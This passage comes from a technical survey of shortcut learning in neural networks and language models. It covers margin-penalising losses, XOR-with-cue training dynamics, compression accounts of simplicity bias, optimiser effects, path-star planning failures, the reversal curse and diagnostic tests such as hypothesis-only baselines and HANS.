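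The result also depends on the cue being large. With *B* = 1, reaching a margin of 1 would take as much weight on the cue as on the stable feature, and most of the advantage of using the cue would disappear. The account therefore fits cues that take up much of the input, such as the landscape around a distant bird, better than faint ones.

### Losses that penalise confidence

If the preference for large margins causes the problem, a different loss should reduce it. A rule that uses only the stable feature gives every training example the same margin, while a rule that combines the cue with noise gives them unequal margins. Puli and colleagues proved that when there are more training examples than numbers in each input, the only linear rule with exactly equal margins puts all its weight on the stable feature.

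They therefore tested four "margin control" losses, which fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise again. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared margin:

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}) + \lambda m^2$$

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises if the model becomes more confident than that. Another version follows the ordinary loss up to a threshold and then mirrors it. Of the last two, one shrinks the model's score before it enters the loss, and the other adds a gentler, logarithmic penalty.

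Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed the squared penalty to remedy gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues point out that a key assumption of the gradient starvation theory fails in their own linear task, although the penalty still works there. Equal margins explain why it works in both cases.

They also trained larger networks on standard datasets for three tasks: the waterbird task, classifying celebrities' hair as blond or not (where the cue is gender), and recognising toxic comments (where the cue is the mention of a demographic group). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the first two rows, the researchers chose the training settings using validation examples whose group they knew. For the last two, they had only the ordinary labels.

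| Loss | Group labels for tuning | Hair colour | Waterbirds | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Squared penalty | Yes | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Ordinary | No | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Squared penalty | No | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

All four margin-control losses beat the ordinary loss on every dataset, with and without group labels. *Just Train Twice* is a popular method that trains one model and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. On toxic comments, it did about as well as the squared penalty with group labels, but without them it scored 53.4%, worse than ordinary training.

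These results are evidence that the loss contributes to shortcuts, since only the loss and its tuning changed, but they are weaker evidence about the mechanism. Each figure averages just two runs, and the standard deviation for the ordinary loss on hair colour reached 9.4 points. Changing the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) also moved the ordinary loss's results on that dataset by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of these settings stop the margins from growing, and the loss curves of the best run are consistent with this. The networks also had more parameters than training examples, and in that case many rules give equal margins, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right one. Even with the penalty, the models misclassified between a fifth and a third of the worst group.

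### Learning XOR beside a linear cue

In the linear task, the cue and the stable feature were equally simple, and the model could memorise. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case where the stable feature is harder to learn than the cue and memorising doesn't help.

Their inputs consist of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The answer is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two: it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, so *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂. Neither number is any use without the other. The third number is a cue that equals the answer in all but a share λ of the examples, and the rest are random. The network has two layers and *p* neurons:

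$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

They trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples. Every batch was new, so fitting the noise in one batch would not have helped with the next.

LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's weights into a part that responds to the cue, a part that responds to the XOR signal and a remainder, and calculated how each part grows. Training goes through three phases:

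- **Alignment.** For a very short time, the cue part of some neurons has the opposite sign to the neuron's output weight $a_j$. These parts shrink, pass through zero and come out with the matching sign.
- **Rapid growth of the cue.** Each step now enlarges the cue part in proportion to its size, so it grows exponentially. The signal part also grows in proportion to its size, but it gets a much smaller head start, by a factor of roughly √*d*. By the end of this phase the network's answer on a typical input is simply the third number.
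- **Suppression of the signal.** For most of training, the examples that fit the cue have large margins, so they contribute little to learning. The growth of the signal part becomes exponentially small as those margins rise.

The last phase looks a lot like gradient starvation. In this phase, when the network can't memorise the counterexamples, each one still affects the weights strongly, but there are too few of them to outweigh the other training examples.

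Margalit Glasgow showed in 2024 that, without the cue, a similar network can learn XOR from only slightly more than *d* examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that with the cue present, after about as much training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the cue and 0% on counterexamples as *d* grows.

The proof assumes an extremely strong correlation. The share of counterexamples λ has to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so it must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a dataset in which the cue is wrong 10% of the time at every input length. Only the third phase needs this assumption, and the first two happen at any fixed λ below one half.

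For a fixed share of counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence of a better outcome. The cue part stops growing when the examples that fit it reach a margin of

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

If the cue is wrong 10% of the time, γ* is 2.2. At that margin the network gives the cue's answer a probability of 90%, which is exactly how often the cue is right. Confidence can't usefully rise any further, so the counterexamples keep contributing and the signal can grow. In an idealised model of a single neuron, the signal then grows exponentially at the rate

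$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*$$

This takes longer when counterexamples are rarer. Suppose the signal part starts at 0.001 and we measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The signal overtakes the cue after about 18 units if 10% of the examples are counterexamples, 84 units if 1% are, and 570 units if 0.1% are. Real networks have many interacting neurons, so these figures show the trend but don't predict any particular training run.

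In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, the cue stayed dominant when λ was small. When λ was large enough, several neurons began responding to the XOR signal, in one run after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept responding to the cue, which shows that a network can learn the right rule and still contain the shortcut.

### Learning as compression

The first two accounts explain which feature the weights come to rely on as training runs. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how the choice depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as a problem of sending the labels to someone who already has the inputs, using as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then sends whatever the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. For *N* examples, the expected total is

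$$\text{total bits} = L + N c$$

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *c* is its average cost per label. That cost is the cross-entropy loss from before, with logarithms to base 2. The hypothesis is that neural networks behave as if they chose the rule with the smallest total.

Suppose a robust rule takes more bits to describe than a shortcut but costs less per label. The two totals are equal when

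$$L_{\text{robust}} + N c_{\text{robust}} = L_{\text{shortcut}} + N c_{\text{shortcut}}$$

and solving for *N* gives the crossover point:

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{robust}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{c_{\text{shortcut}} - c_{\text{robust}}}$$

The numerator is the number of extra bits needed to describe the robust rule, and the denominator is the number of bits that rule saves on each label. With fewer than *N** labels, the shortcut gives the shorter message.

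The cows and camels example works here too, with invented description lengths. The background rule takes 200 bits to describe. It is right 90% of the time, so encoding each label takes another 0.47 bits (the loss of 0.33 from the earlier table, converted to bits). A rule based on the animal's shape takes 2,000 bits to describe and 0.20 bits per label. The shape rule needs 1,800 more bits to describe but 0.27 fewer bits per label, so its total becomes shorter after about 6,700 examples (1,800 / 0.27).

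A third rule uses the animal's shape, but it also uses small details to identify which farm each photograph came from, and therefore which animals are kept there. The rule takes 12,000 bits to describe, and each label then takes 0.15 bits to encode.

| Rule | Total for 1,000 photographs | For 20,000 | For 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | **670** | 9,600 | 470,200 |
| Shape | 2,200 | **6,000** | 202,000 |
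| Shape and farm | 12,150 | 15,000 | **162,000** |

More data first removes a simple shortcut and can later introduce a complicated one. The background rule gives the shortest message for the small dataset, the shape rule for the middle one, and the rule that uses both shape and farm for the largest. This last rule overtakes the shape rule at 10,000 / 0.05, or 200,000 photographs. Beyond that point, a network that minimised the total message length would use details that mislead it on any farm missing from the training data.

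The second change happens only if the complicated cue carries information that the robust feature lacks, as the marker did in the shadow example. If shape alone determined every label, knowing the farm would not improve the predictions. The formula also shows why rare counterexamples are a problem. With a perfect shape rule, the first crossover would come at about 3,800 photographs if the background predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, but at about 22,000 if it did so 99% of the time.

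The first change has the same effect under the maximum-margin account. If the number of noise inputs and the share of counterexamples stay fixed, a larger training set contains more counterexamples, and at some point the model has too few noise inputs to memorise them all.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was below five. In one set of experiments, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

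In another set, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. They also split the images into two equal groups with opposite colour codes, so colour alone was useless. A pattern in the last column of pixels revealed the group, and the group and colour together gave the correct label. But each group had 50 patterns, and the networks had to learn them all. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns and colour when they had a lot.

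To predict where these switches would happen, the researchers estimated the description length of each rule. They trained separate networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss each network accumulated before learning its feature. A rule is "simple" on this measure if a network can learn it from few examples. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations. The networks abandoned colour sooner when it was less reliable, and switched to the patterns later when there were more of them.

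That is strong evidence that how quickly a network learns each feature by itself predicts which one it will use when both are present. It doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape, because ease is measured from the network's own behaviour. The theory also predicts a sudden switch from one feature to the other, but the real networks switched gradually and used some of both in between.

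### Does the optimiser matter?

In all three accounts, the training method is part of the reason the model prefers one feature, so a model trained with a different optimiser might learn a different rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model.

An update to a layer's weights can be split into several independent directions, each with its own strength. SGD moves along each direction in proportion to its strength, while Muon makes all the strengths equal. In a two-layer linear network, SGD therefore learns a component of strength *s* in time proportional to 1/*s*, while a simplified version of Muon takes time proportional to √*s*. If one component has a strength of 4 and another a strength of 1, SGD learns the strong one four times as fast. Muon learns both at the same rate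 and finishes the weak one in half the time that the strong one takes.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that whether SGD is more vulnerable to shortcuts than Muon depends on the cue. Earlier work by Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues had argued that SGD's simplicity bias is a disadvantage when the data contain spurious features. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, with its position indicating the digit. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the one drawn. The network trained with SGD more often classified the images by the drawing, while the one trained with Muon more often classified them by the pixel.

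The researchers also varied the brightness of the pixel. SGD did better than Muon on images without the pixel if the pixel had been dim during training, and worse if it had been bright. SGD concentrates on the strongest feature first, which helps when that feature is the digit. A preference for simple or strong features is therefore harmful only when the shortcut is simpler or stronger than the reliable feature.

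In another experiment, small transformers (the type of network behind language models) learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The one trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, nearly as well as in steps of 2. Those trained with Muon and with Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, did poorly on the new step. This shows that a network can learn different rules from the same data depending on the optimiser. It isn't an example of a shortcut in the strict sense, because the data contained no misleading cue.

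All of these experiments took minutes on a single graphics processor. They don't give developers a reason to go back to SGD, which tends to become unstable on very large models.

### From small models to foundation models

These small models show that a shortcut can form even when every label is correct, a perfect feature is available and the network is able to use it. In the linear task, one formed even though the training loss was almost zero. Confirming that a foundation model meets all these conditions therefore can't rule out a shortcut. The small models also show what to vary in larger experiments: the share of counterexamples, the strength of the cue, the amount of data, the loss and the optimiser.

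They can't provide the numbers, and some of their assumptions fit large models badly. The maximum-margin argument assumes that a model can classify the data perfectly. In next-word prediction, several continuations are often acceptable, so a model can't keep lowering its loss on new text by becoming more confident. The argument fits fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset better than pretraining. Puli and colleagues leave tasks with ambiguous labels for later work.

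The XOR network is trained on new examples at every step, which is closer to pretraining, where a model may be trained on most of its text only once or a few times. But LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a two-layer network with one signal and one cue, while a language model has many layers and its training data contains many overlapping cues.

The compression account is harder to apply to a pretrained model, which doesn't start from nothing. Marty and colleagues suggest that such a model has already learned part of the robust rule during pretraining. If that reduced the extra bits needed for the shape rule from 1,800 to 180, the crossover would come at about 670 photographs instead of 6,700. But pretraining could also reduce the bits needed for the complicated cue. If the 10,000 extra bits for recognising farms fell to 1,000, the network would start to use farms as a cue at 20,000 photographs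 instead of 200,000. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, so researchers have to test this in experiments on large models.

If a fine-tuned model relies on a cue, developers could check its accuracy on the counterexamples in its own training set to help tell which of the first two mechanisms is responsible. In the linear task, the model memorised the training counterexamples, getting them all right but failing on new ones. In the XOR task with very rare counterexamples, the network never learned the signal and got the counterexamples wrong even during training.

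## Does next-token prediction itself teach shortcuts?

In the examples so far, the misleading cue came from the data, such as a background, a marker or a coloured digit. Next-token prediction, the main pretraining objective for language models, may also create one. During training, the model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct tokens before it, and it can learn to rely on those tokens instead of working the answer out.

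A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the question is *p* and the correct answer consists of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The earlier tokens in this formula are always the correct ones, even where the model would have predicted something else. This practice, called teacher forcing, makes training fast because the model can process every position at once. When the model generates text after training, it continues from its own output instead.

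A common criticism of next-token prediction is that errors build up as the model generates text. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, pointed out that this criticism assumes training has produced a good next-token predictor. They argued that on some tasks teacher forcing prevents the model from learning one.

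### A path with one hard step

Their "path-star" task uses a graph in which several arms of equal length lead away from a start node. Here is a small one with two arms:

```
      8 → 2 → 7
    ↗
  5
    ↘
      3 → 9 → 4
```

The model receives the edges in random order (2→7, 5→3, 9→4, 8→2, 5→8, 3→9), followed by the start node (5) and a goal at the end of one arm (say, 7). It has to write the path 5, 8, 2, 7.

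| Token to predict | Path revealed so far | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Copy the start node |
| 8 | 5 | Trace back from 7 to 2, then to 8 |
| 2 | 5, 8 | Look up the edge that begins with 8 |
| 7 | 5, 8, 2 | Look up the edge that begins with 2 |

Only the 8 is hard to predict, because edges lead from 5 to both 8 and 3. The model could find it by tracing back from the goal, since every node has only one node before it. Predicting the 2 could have helped the model learn to do this. If the model weren't shown the 8, it would have to find the 2 by going back one step from 7, and one more step back would give the 8. But teacher forcing shows the model the 8, so it can find the 2 by following the edge from 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse.

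Once the model has learned the lookup, its loss on the later tokens is close to zero and they hardly change the weights any more, so only the first token is left to learn from. A model that gives each arm a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 on that token, or 0.17 averaged over all four. Improving on this is difficult because a partly correct procedure doesn't lower the loss. Suppose that tracing an arm back takes four steps, with ten possible operations at each step. Only one of the 10,000 combinations leads to the right node, and the others do no better than guessing. Under assumptions like these, the time needed to find the right procedure grows exponentially with the length of the path.

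More data of the same kind would not discourage the lookup, because no path contradicts it. The edge that begins with 8 always leads to the next node. By contrast, a larger set of animal photographs contains more cows on sand, which contradict the background rule. The lookup is a correct rule, and it does harm only because the model can use it to fit the examples that could have taught it to trace back. In use, the model guesses an arm and then confidently follows the lookup to the end of it.

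### Accuracy at the level of guessing

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two small models from scratch, a transformer and a recurrent Mamba model, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained language model. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape, and the test graphs had the same shape with new labels, so the test was in-distribution. The three models got 48.5% to 49.8% of the paths right on graphs with two arms, and 19.1% to 20.2% on graphs with five arms.

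The researchers then gave the models a random first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that node's arm at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The models also reached perfect accuracy on these training graphs, so they must have memorised the first steps there. The failure at the first step is therefore overfitting in the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, although a shortcut elsewhere in the answer caused it.

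Two changes to the training tested this explanation. In "teacherless" training, dummy tokens replaced the revealed path, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In reversed training, the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start. The table shows the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large got right.

| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
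| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Teacherless training either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. It failed on the larger graphs because the model couldn't fit even the training data. The small transformer solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba solved none. Where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the nodes near the goal first, as we would expect if it was tracing the path back from the goal.

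Reversed training still uses teacher forcing, and it worked on every graph in the table. Revealing the correct tokens therefore does harm only when the model must write the hardest step first. Another control experiment removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone. The model still guessed, so the step is hard to learn even on its own, and the lookup doesn't actively interfere with learning it.

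### Is the objective to blame?

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, asked why the first step is so hard when the goal node is enough to determine it. Small transformers with the usual language-model design, in which each position can use only earlier positions, also failed in this study. They succeeded in all 11 runs, with two to five arms, when the question came before the graph and only whole arms were shuffled, so each arm's edges stayed in order. But this success may rest on another shortcut. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, noted that the correct first node is then always a fixed distance before the goal in the list, so the model can find it by position.

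Stronger evidence came from a model with a separate encoder, which can read the whole graph description in both directions. It trained with teacher forcing on fully shuffled edges, and each graph appeared again with a different goal to discourage memorising. On graphs with three arms, 3 of 11 runs succeeded, compared with 5 of 11 when each graph appeared with all three goals. Teacher forcing alone therefore doesn't make the task unlearnable, although the usual design failed in every run with shuffled edges.

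In the 2025 paper, Frydenlund got the usual design to learn the task as well. Fresh graphs throughout training, 100 million in total, were not enough, even with nine nodes per graph. Several small changes to the training did work on small graphs:

- hiding some of the revealed nodes
- mixing arms of different lengths
- choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm

The last change leaves the lookup fully available. It helps because some goals are now only a step or two from the start, so the model can build on easier versions of the same problem. Training can therefore succeed without blocking the lookup, as long as the model gets the intermediate lessons another way. This refutes the claim that the lookup makes failure inevitable, but it supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's view that the model fails because it lacks those lessons. None of the changes worked reliably on larger graphs.

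In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept next-token prediction but changed the training text. In half of the examples, they copied a later part of the path, between two special markers, to just before the hard step. After training on the changed text, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms perfectly, even when it wrote the path without markers, whereas after ordinary training it only guessed. On paths of ten nodes, the model trained on the changed text still guessed when it wrote the path directly, but it reached 91% accuracy when it first wrote its own intermediate goal.

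They also found that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved graphs with two or five arms and five nodes per path after ordinary training on 200,000 examples. It still guessed when there were 20 arms or ten nodes per path. The original failure on the smallest graphs therefore doesn't extend to all pretrained models. Thankaraj and colleagues speculate that larger models are better at preparing for later tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan had warned that pretraining data might include examples of step-by-step path-finding, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

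### How much data, and how far ahead?

With enough fresh examples, even small next-token models can learn the task from scratch. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) counted how many examples, up to a limit of 50 million, each model needed to get more than 95% of paths right. As the graphs grew, the number rose steeply for next-token models but much more slowly for diffusion language models, which start from a masked sequence and can fill in the blanks in any order. The diffusion models filled in the path backwards from the goal. They lost their advantage when they had to predict only the first step and so couldn't fill in the rest of the path first.

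The next-token models in this study also learned to predict the graph descriptions. Trainin and colleagues found that training on the paths alone took far more examples, which may be why Frydenlund's models still guessed after 100 million examples. The argument about unlimited data is therefore right that the lookup stays available however many examples there are, but it is too pessimistic about learning the first step.

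Another alternative is multi-token prediction, in which extra outputs predict several future tokens at once. DeepSeek used a version of it for its V3 model. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the extra outputs only during training, and their models still generated one token at a time. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting two tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 examples. Next-token training stayed at 50% for every amount of data they tried.

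To test whether blocking the lookup explained this gain, they built a tree that branches at every step, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token models now improved with more data and parameters, which is further evidence that the lookup had limited them. But multi-token models still did better in most settings, so the objective matters even without the lookup. In a simplified two-layer model, Huang and colleagues proved that the extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal. That layer learns to find the goal, and the next layer learns to trace the path back from it.

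The benefit of multi-token prediction varies by task. On 3-SAT problems, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Multi-token prediction also doesn't reliably fix the path-star failure. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a multi-token model with four outputs failed on a graph with five arms of five nodes, while a model that learned the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly.

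There is little evidence from ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that next-token training would produce arbitrary plot twists, because a writer must plan a story's resolution before its beginning. Thankaraj and colleagues added future text to the training data and tested the resulting model on short children's stories, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the model was given a goal for the story, GPT-4 preferred its version to that of an ordinary model with example prompts 76.5% of the time. Without a goal, GPT-4 preferred the new model's stories only 40.4% of the time. The added text therefore made stories easier to steer, but there was no sign that the model planned better without a goal.

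### When the model knows the graph by heart

The path-star failure arises when the graph is in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead had models memorise one large graph. Some training examples were single edges, and others gave the end of an arm and the full path to it. The models were then tested on arms whose edges they had learned but whose full paths they had never seen. Next-token models reached up to 100% accuracy on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, where a guess among thousands of arms would almost always be wrong.

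One explanation they considered was that the lookup is slow to learn from memory, so the later tokens could still teach the model to trace back. The model should then learn the nodes nearest the goal first, but it learned them in no particular order. The other explanation was that the first step had become easy, and models trained on that step alone did learn it. This may be because nodes on the same arm end up close together in the model's internal representations, so it can pick the neighbour of the start node that lies closest to the goal. This arrangement appeared even when the model had trained only on single edges.

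A model can therefore learn a whole graph from individual edges through next-token prediction, at least in this artificial setting. Noroozizadeh and colleagues couldn't fully explain why training favours a representation of the whole graph over a plain list of edges, even though the list is easier to find. On the large graphs, they also had to include every edge in both directions.

### Learning a fact in one direction

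They included the reversed edges because of the "reversal curse", in which a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to complete "B is A". Suppose a training text contains the invented sentence "The architect of Marrow Bridge is Ilse Tanner". Next-token training on this sentence teaches the model to predict "Ilse Tanner" from the words before it, but not to predict "Marrow Bridge" from "Ilse Tanner". A model that has stored the fact in only one direction can therefore still have a very low loss.

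This is a case of underspecification, but it isn't clearly a shortcut. The model lacks an association that training never required, rather than relying on a cue that later misleads it. The problem also affects facts stored in the weights more than text in the prompt. In the reversed path-star task, models learned to read edges backwards almost perfectly, although the prompt listed each edge only in the forward direction.

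Training a model to predict hidden words from the text on both sides can reduce the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two such objectives on four sets of reversal tests. The models could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict its first part, such as "Marrow Bridge", from the rest. Their internal activations suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. On this evidence, these objectives work much like adding the reversed sentence to the data, and don't give the model a single fact that it can use in both directions.

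Diffusion language models also predict words from both sides, but *DiffER* (2026) found that they still suffer from the reversal curse. It attributes this partly to training data that state relations in one direction more often than the other. The curse therefore depends on both the objective and the data, so changing the objective alone reduces it but does not remove it.

### Models that reason before they answer

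Many current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In the small graph above, a model could first write 7, 2, 8, 5 and then copy the nodes in reverse. Every step would be a simple lookup, and the success of reversed training shows that models can learn those lookups. The path-star failure is thus a limit on answering immediately, and doesn't establish that a next-token model can't plan by writing out intermediate steps.

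The model still has to learn what to write. Frydenlund trained models to list the nodes of the correct arm, in any order, before giving the path. Listing the nodes backwards would have made the task easy, but the models didn't discover that order. In another version, the models first had to pair the beginning of each arm with its end, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Extra writing helps when it breaks the problem into steps the model can learn, and the training examples may have to demonstrate those steps.

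In reinforcement learning, the model writes the whole answer itself instead of being shown the correct path, so following the lookup after a wrong first step now gives a wrong answer. But if only the final answer is rewarded, a model that guesses between two arms still earns the reward half the time, and the reward carries no information about how to trace back. If the model sometimes writes the path backwards first, those attempts will succeed more often and training can reinforce them, so the outcome should depend on what the pretrained model already tries. This follows from how the training works, but the path-star experiments above don't test it because they all used prediction losses.

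Written reasoning offers less help with the reversal curse. A model that can't name Marrow Bridge when asked what Ilse Tanner designed could list bridges and recall the architect of each, but this works only if the list includes Marrow Bridge. Reinforcement learning could reward that strategy when it succeeds, but it can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

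## What experiments show that a model relies on a shortcut?

To show that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers have to demonstrate that its answers depend on a particular cue. A drop in accuracy on new data isn't enough alone, because the new examples may be harder or contain words that were rare in the model's training data. Researchers mainly use five kinds of test, most of which they developed between 2018 and 2022 on models far smaller than today's.

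### Predicting the answer from the cue alone

Researchers often test for shortcuts using natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In SNLI, a large dataset for this task, the premises are photo captions, and paid workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

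It should be impossible to do natural language inference well without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer. On MNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it got 53.9% right, compared with 35.4% for the most common answer.

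The workers' habits had left cues in the data. They often used words like "nobody" and "no" to write contradictions, and they often wrote entailments by making the caption vaguer, such as by changing "dog" to "animal". Their instructions may have encouraged these vaguer entailments, because the sample caption described two dogs in a field and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs.

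Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten natural language inference datasets without showing it the premises. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common answer. One of the six includes questions such as whether a person in the sentence was aware of what happened. The network scored 86.6% on that dataset, while the best published system, which did see the premises, scored 80.6%.

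These results show that a shortcut is available, but a model that reads both sentences may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a model that used only those cues, as the classifier did, would have got nearly all the hard examples wrong, so the three models must have used the premise too.

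In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether full NLI models ignore the premise. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model got right and edited the premise so that a different answer became correct. The full models did use the premise, even when a strong cue in the hypothesis pointed to another answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the comparison to more tasks and datasets, and found that some full models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

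A cue-only test can also miss a cue that is split between two sentences. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. The two words together revealed the answer, but neither did alone. A model that saw both sentences could therefore score 100% without understanding either, while models that saw just one could only guess.

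The same test is now useful for checking benchmarks for AI agents. In some of these, the task is to identify the step where the agent went wrong in a recorded failed run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that in one such benchmark, τ-bench, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the step was labelled by convention, often as the point where the agent gave up. Where few failures had a real decisive step, a rule that picked the last step every time was nearly always right. When the researchers counted only confirmed steps, rules based on position did little better than chance.

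### Making the cue and the stable feature disagree

A conflict test uses examples in which the cue points to one answer and the stable feature to another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the best-known one, HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference*. They suspected that models assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit this rule and 261 contradict it.

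HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs covering this rule and two narrower versions of it. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS. The last two columns give its accuracy in per cent.

| Rule: assume entailment if the hypothesis is... | Example where the rule fails | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
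| made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| a complete phrase or clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

Guessing between two possible answers would score 50%, so BERT did far worse than chance on the pairs where the rules fail. Three older kinds of model did even worse on most of these pairs.

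HANS is also harder than MNLI for people, which could explain part of the drop. Paid workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors.

It is harder to tell from the test which rule a model follows. Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" to any unfamiliar-looking sentence would score about the same as one that relied on overlap. BERT's errors were also too uneven for a single rule about overlap to explain. BERT always accepted that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge", but it rejected 39% of the false conclusions drawn from premises such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist".

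The basic result still holds for BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule fails. BERT is old and small, so this is weak evidence about current systems. Researchers have since built conflict tests around sentence patterns for much larger language models.

### Editing one feature of an input

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an input and leaves the rest unchanged. If the correct answer stays the same but the model's answer changes, the edited feature must have influenced the model's answer. The two versions are nearly identical, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the changed answer than it is to explain errors on a separate test set such as HANS.

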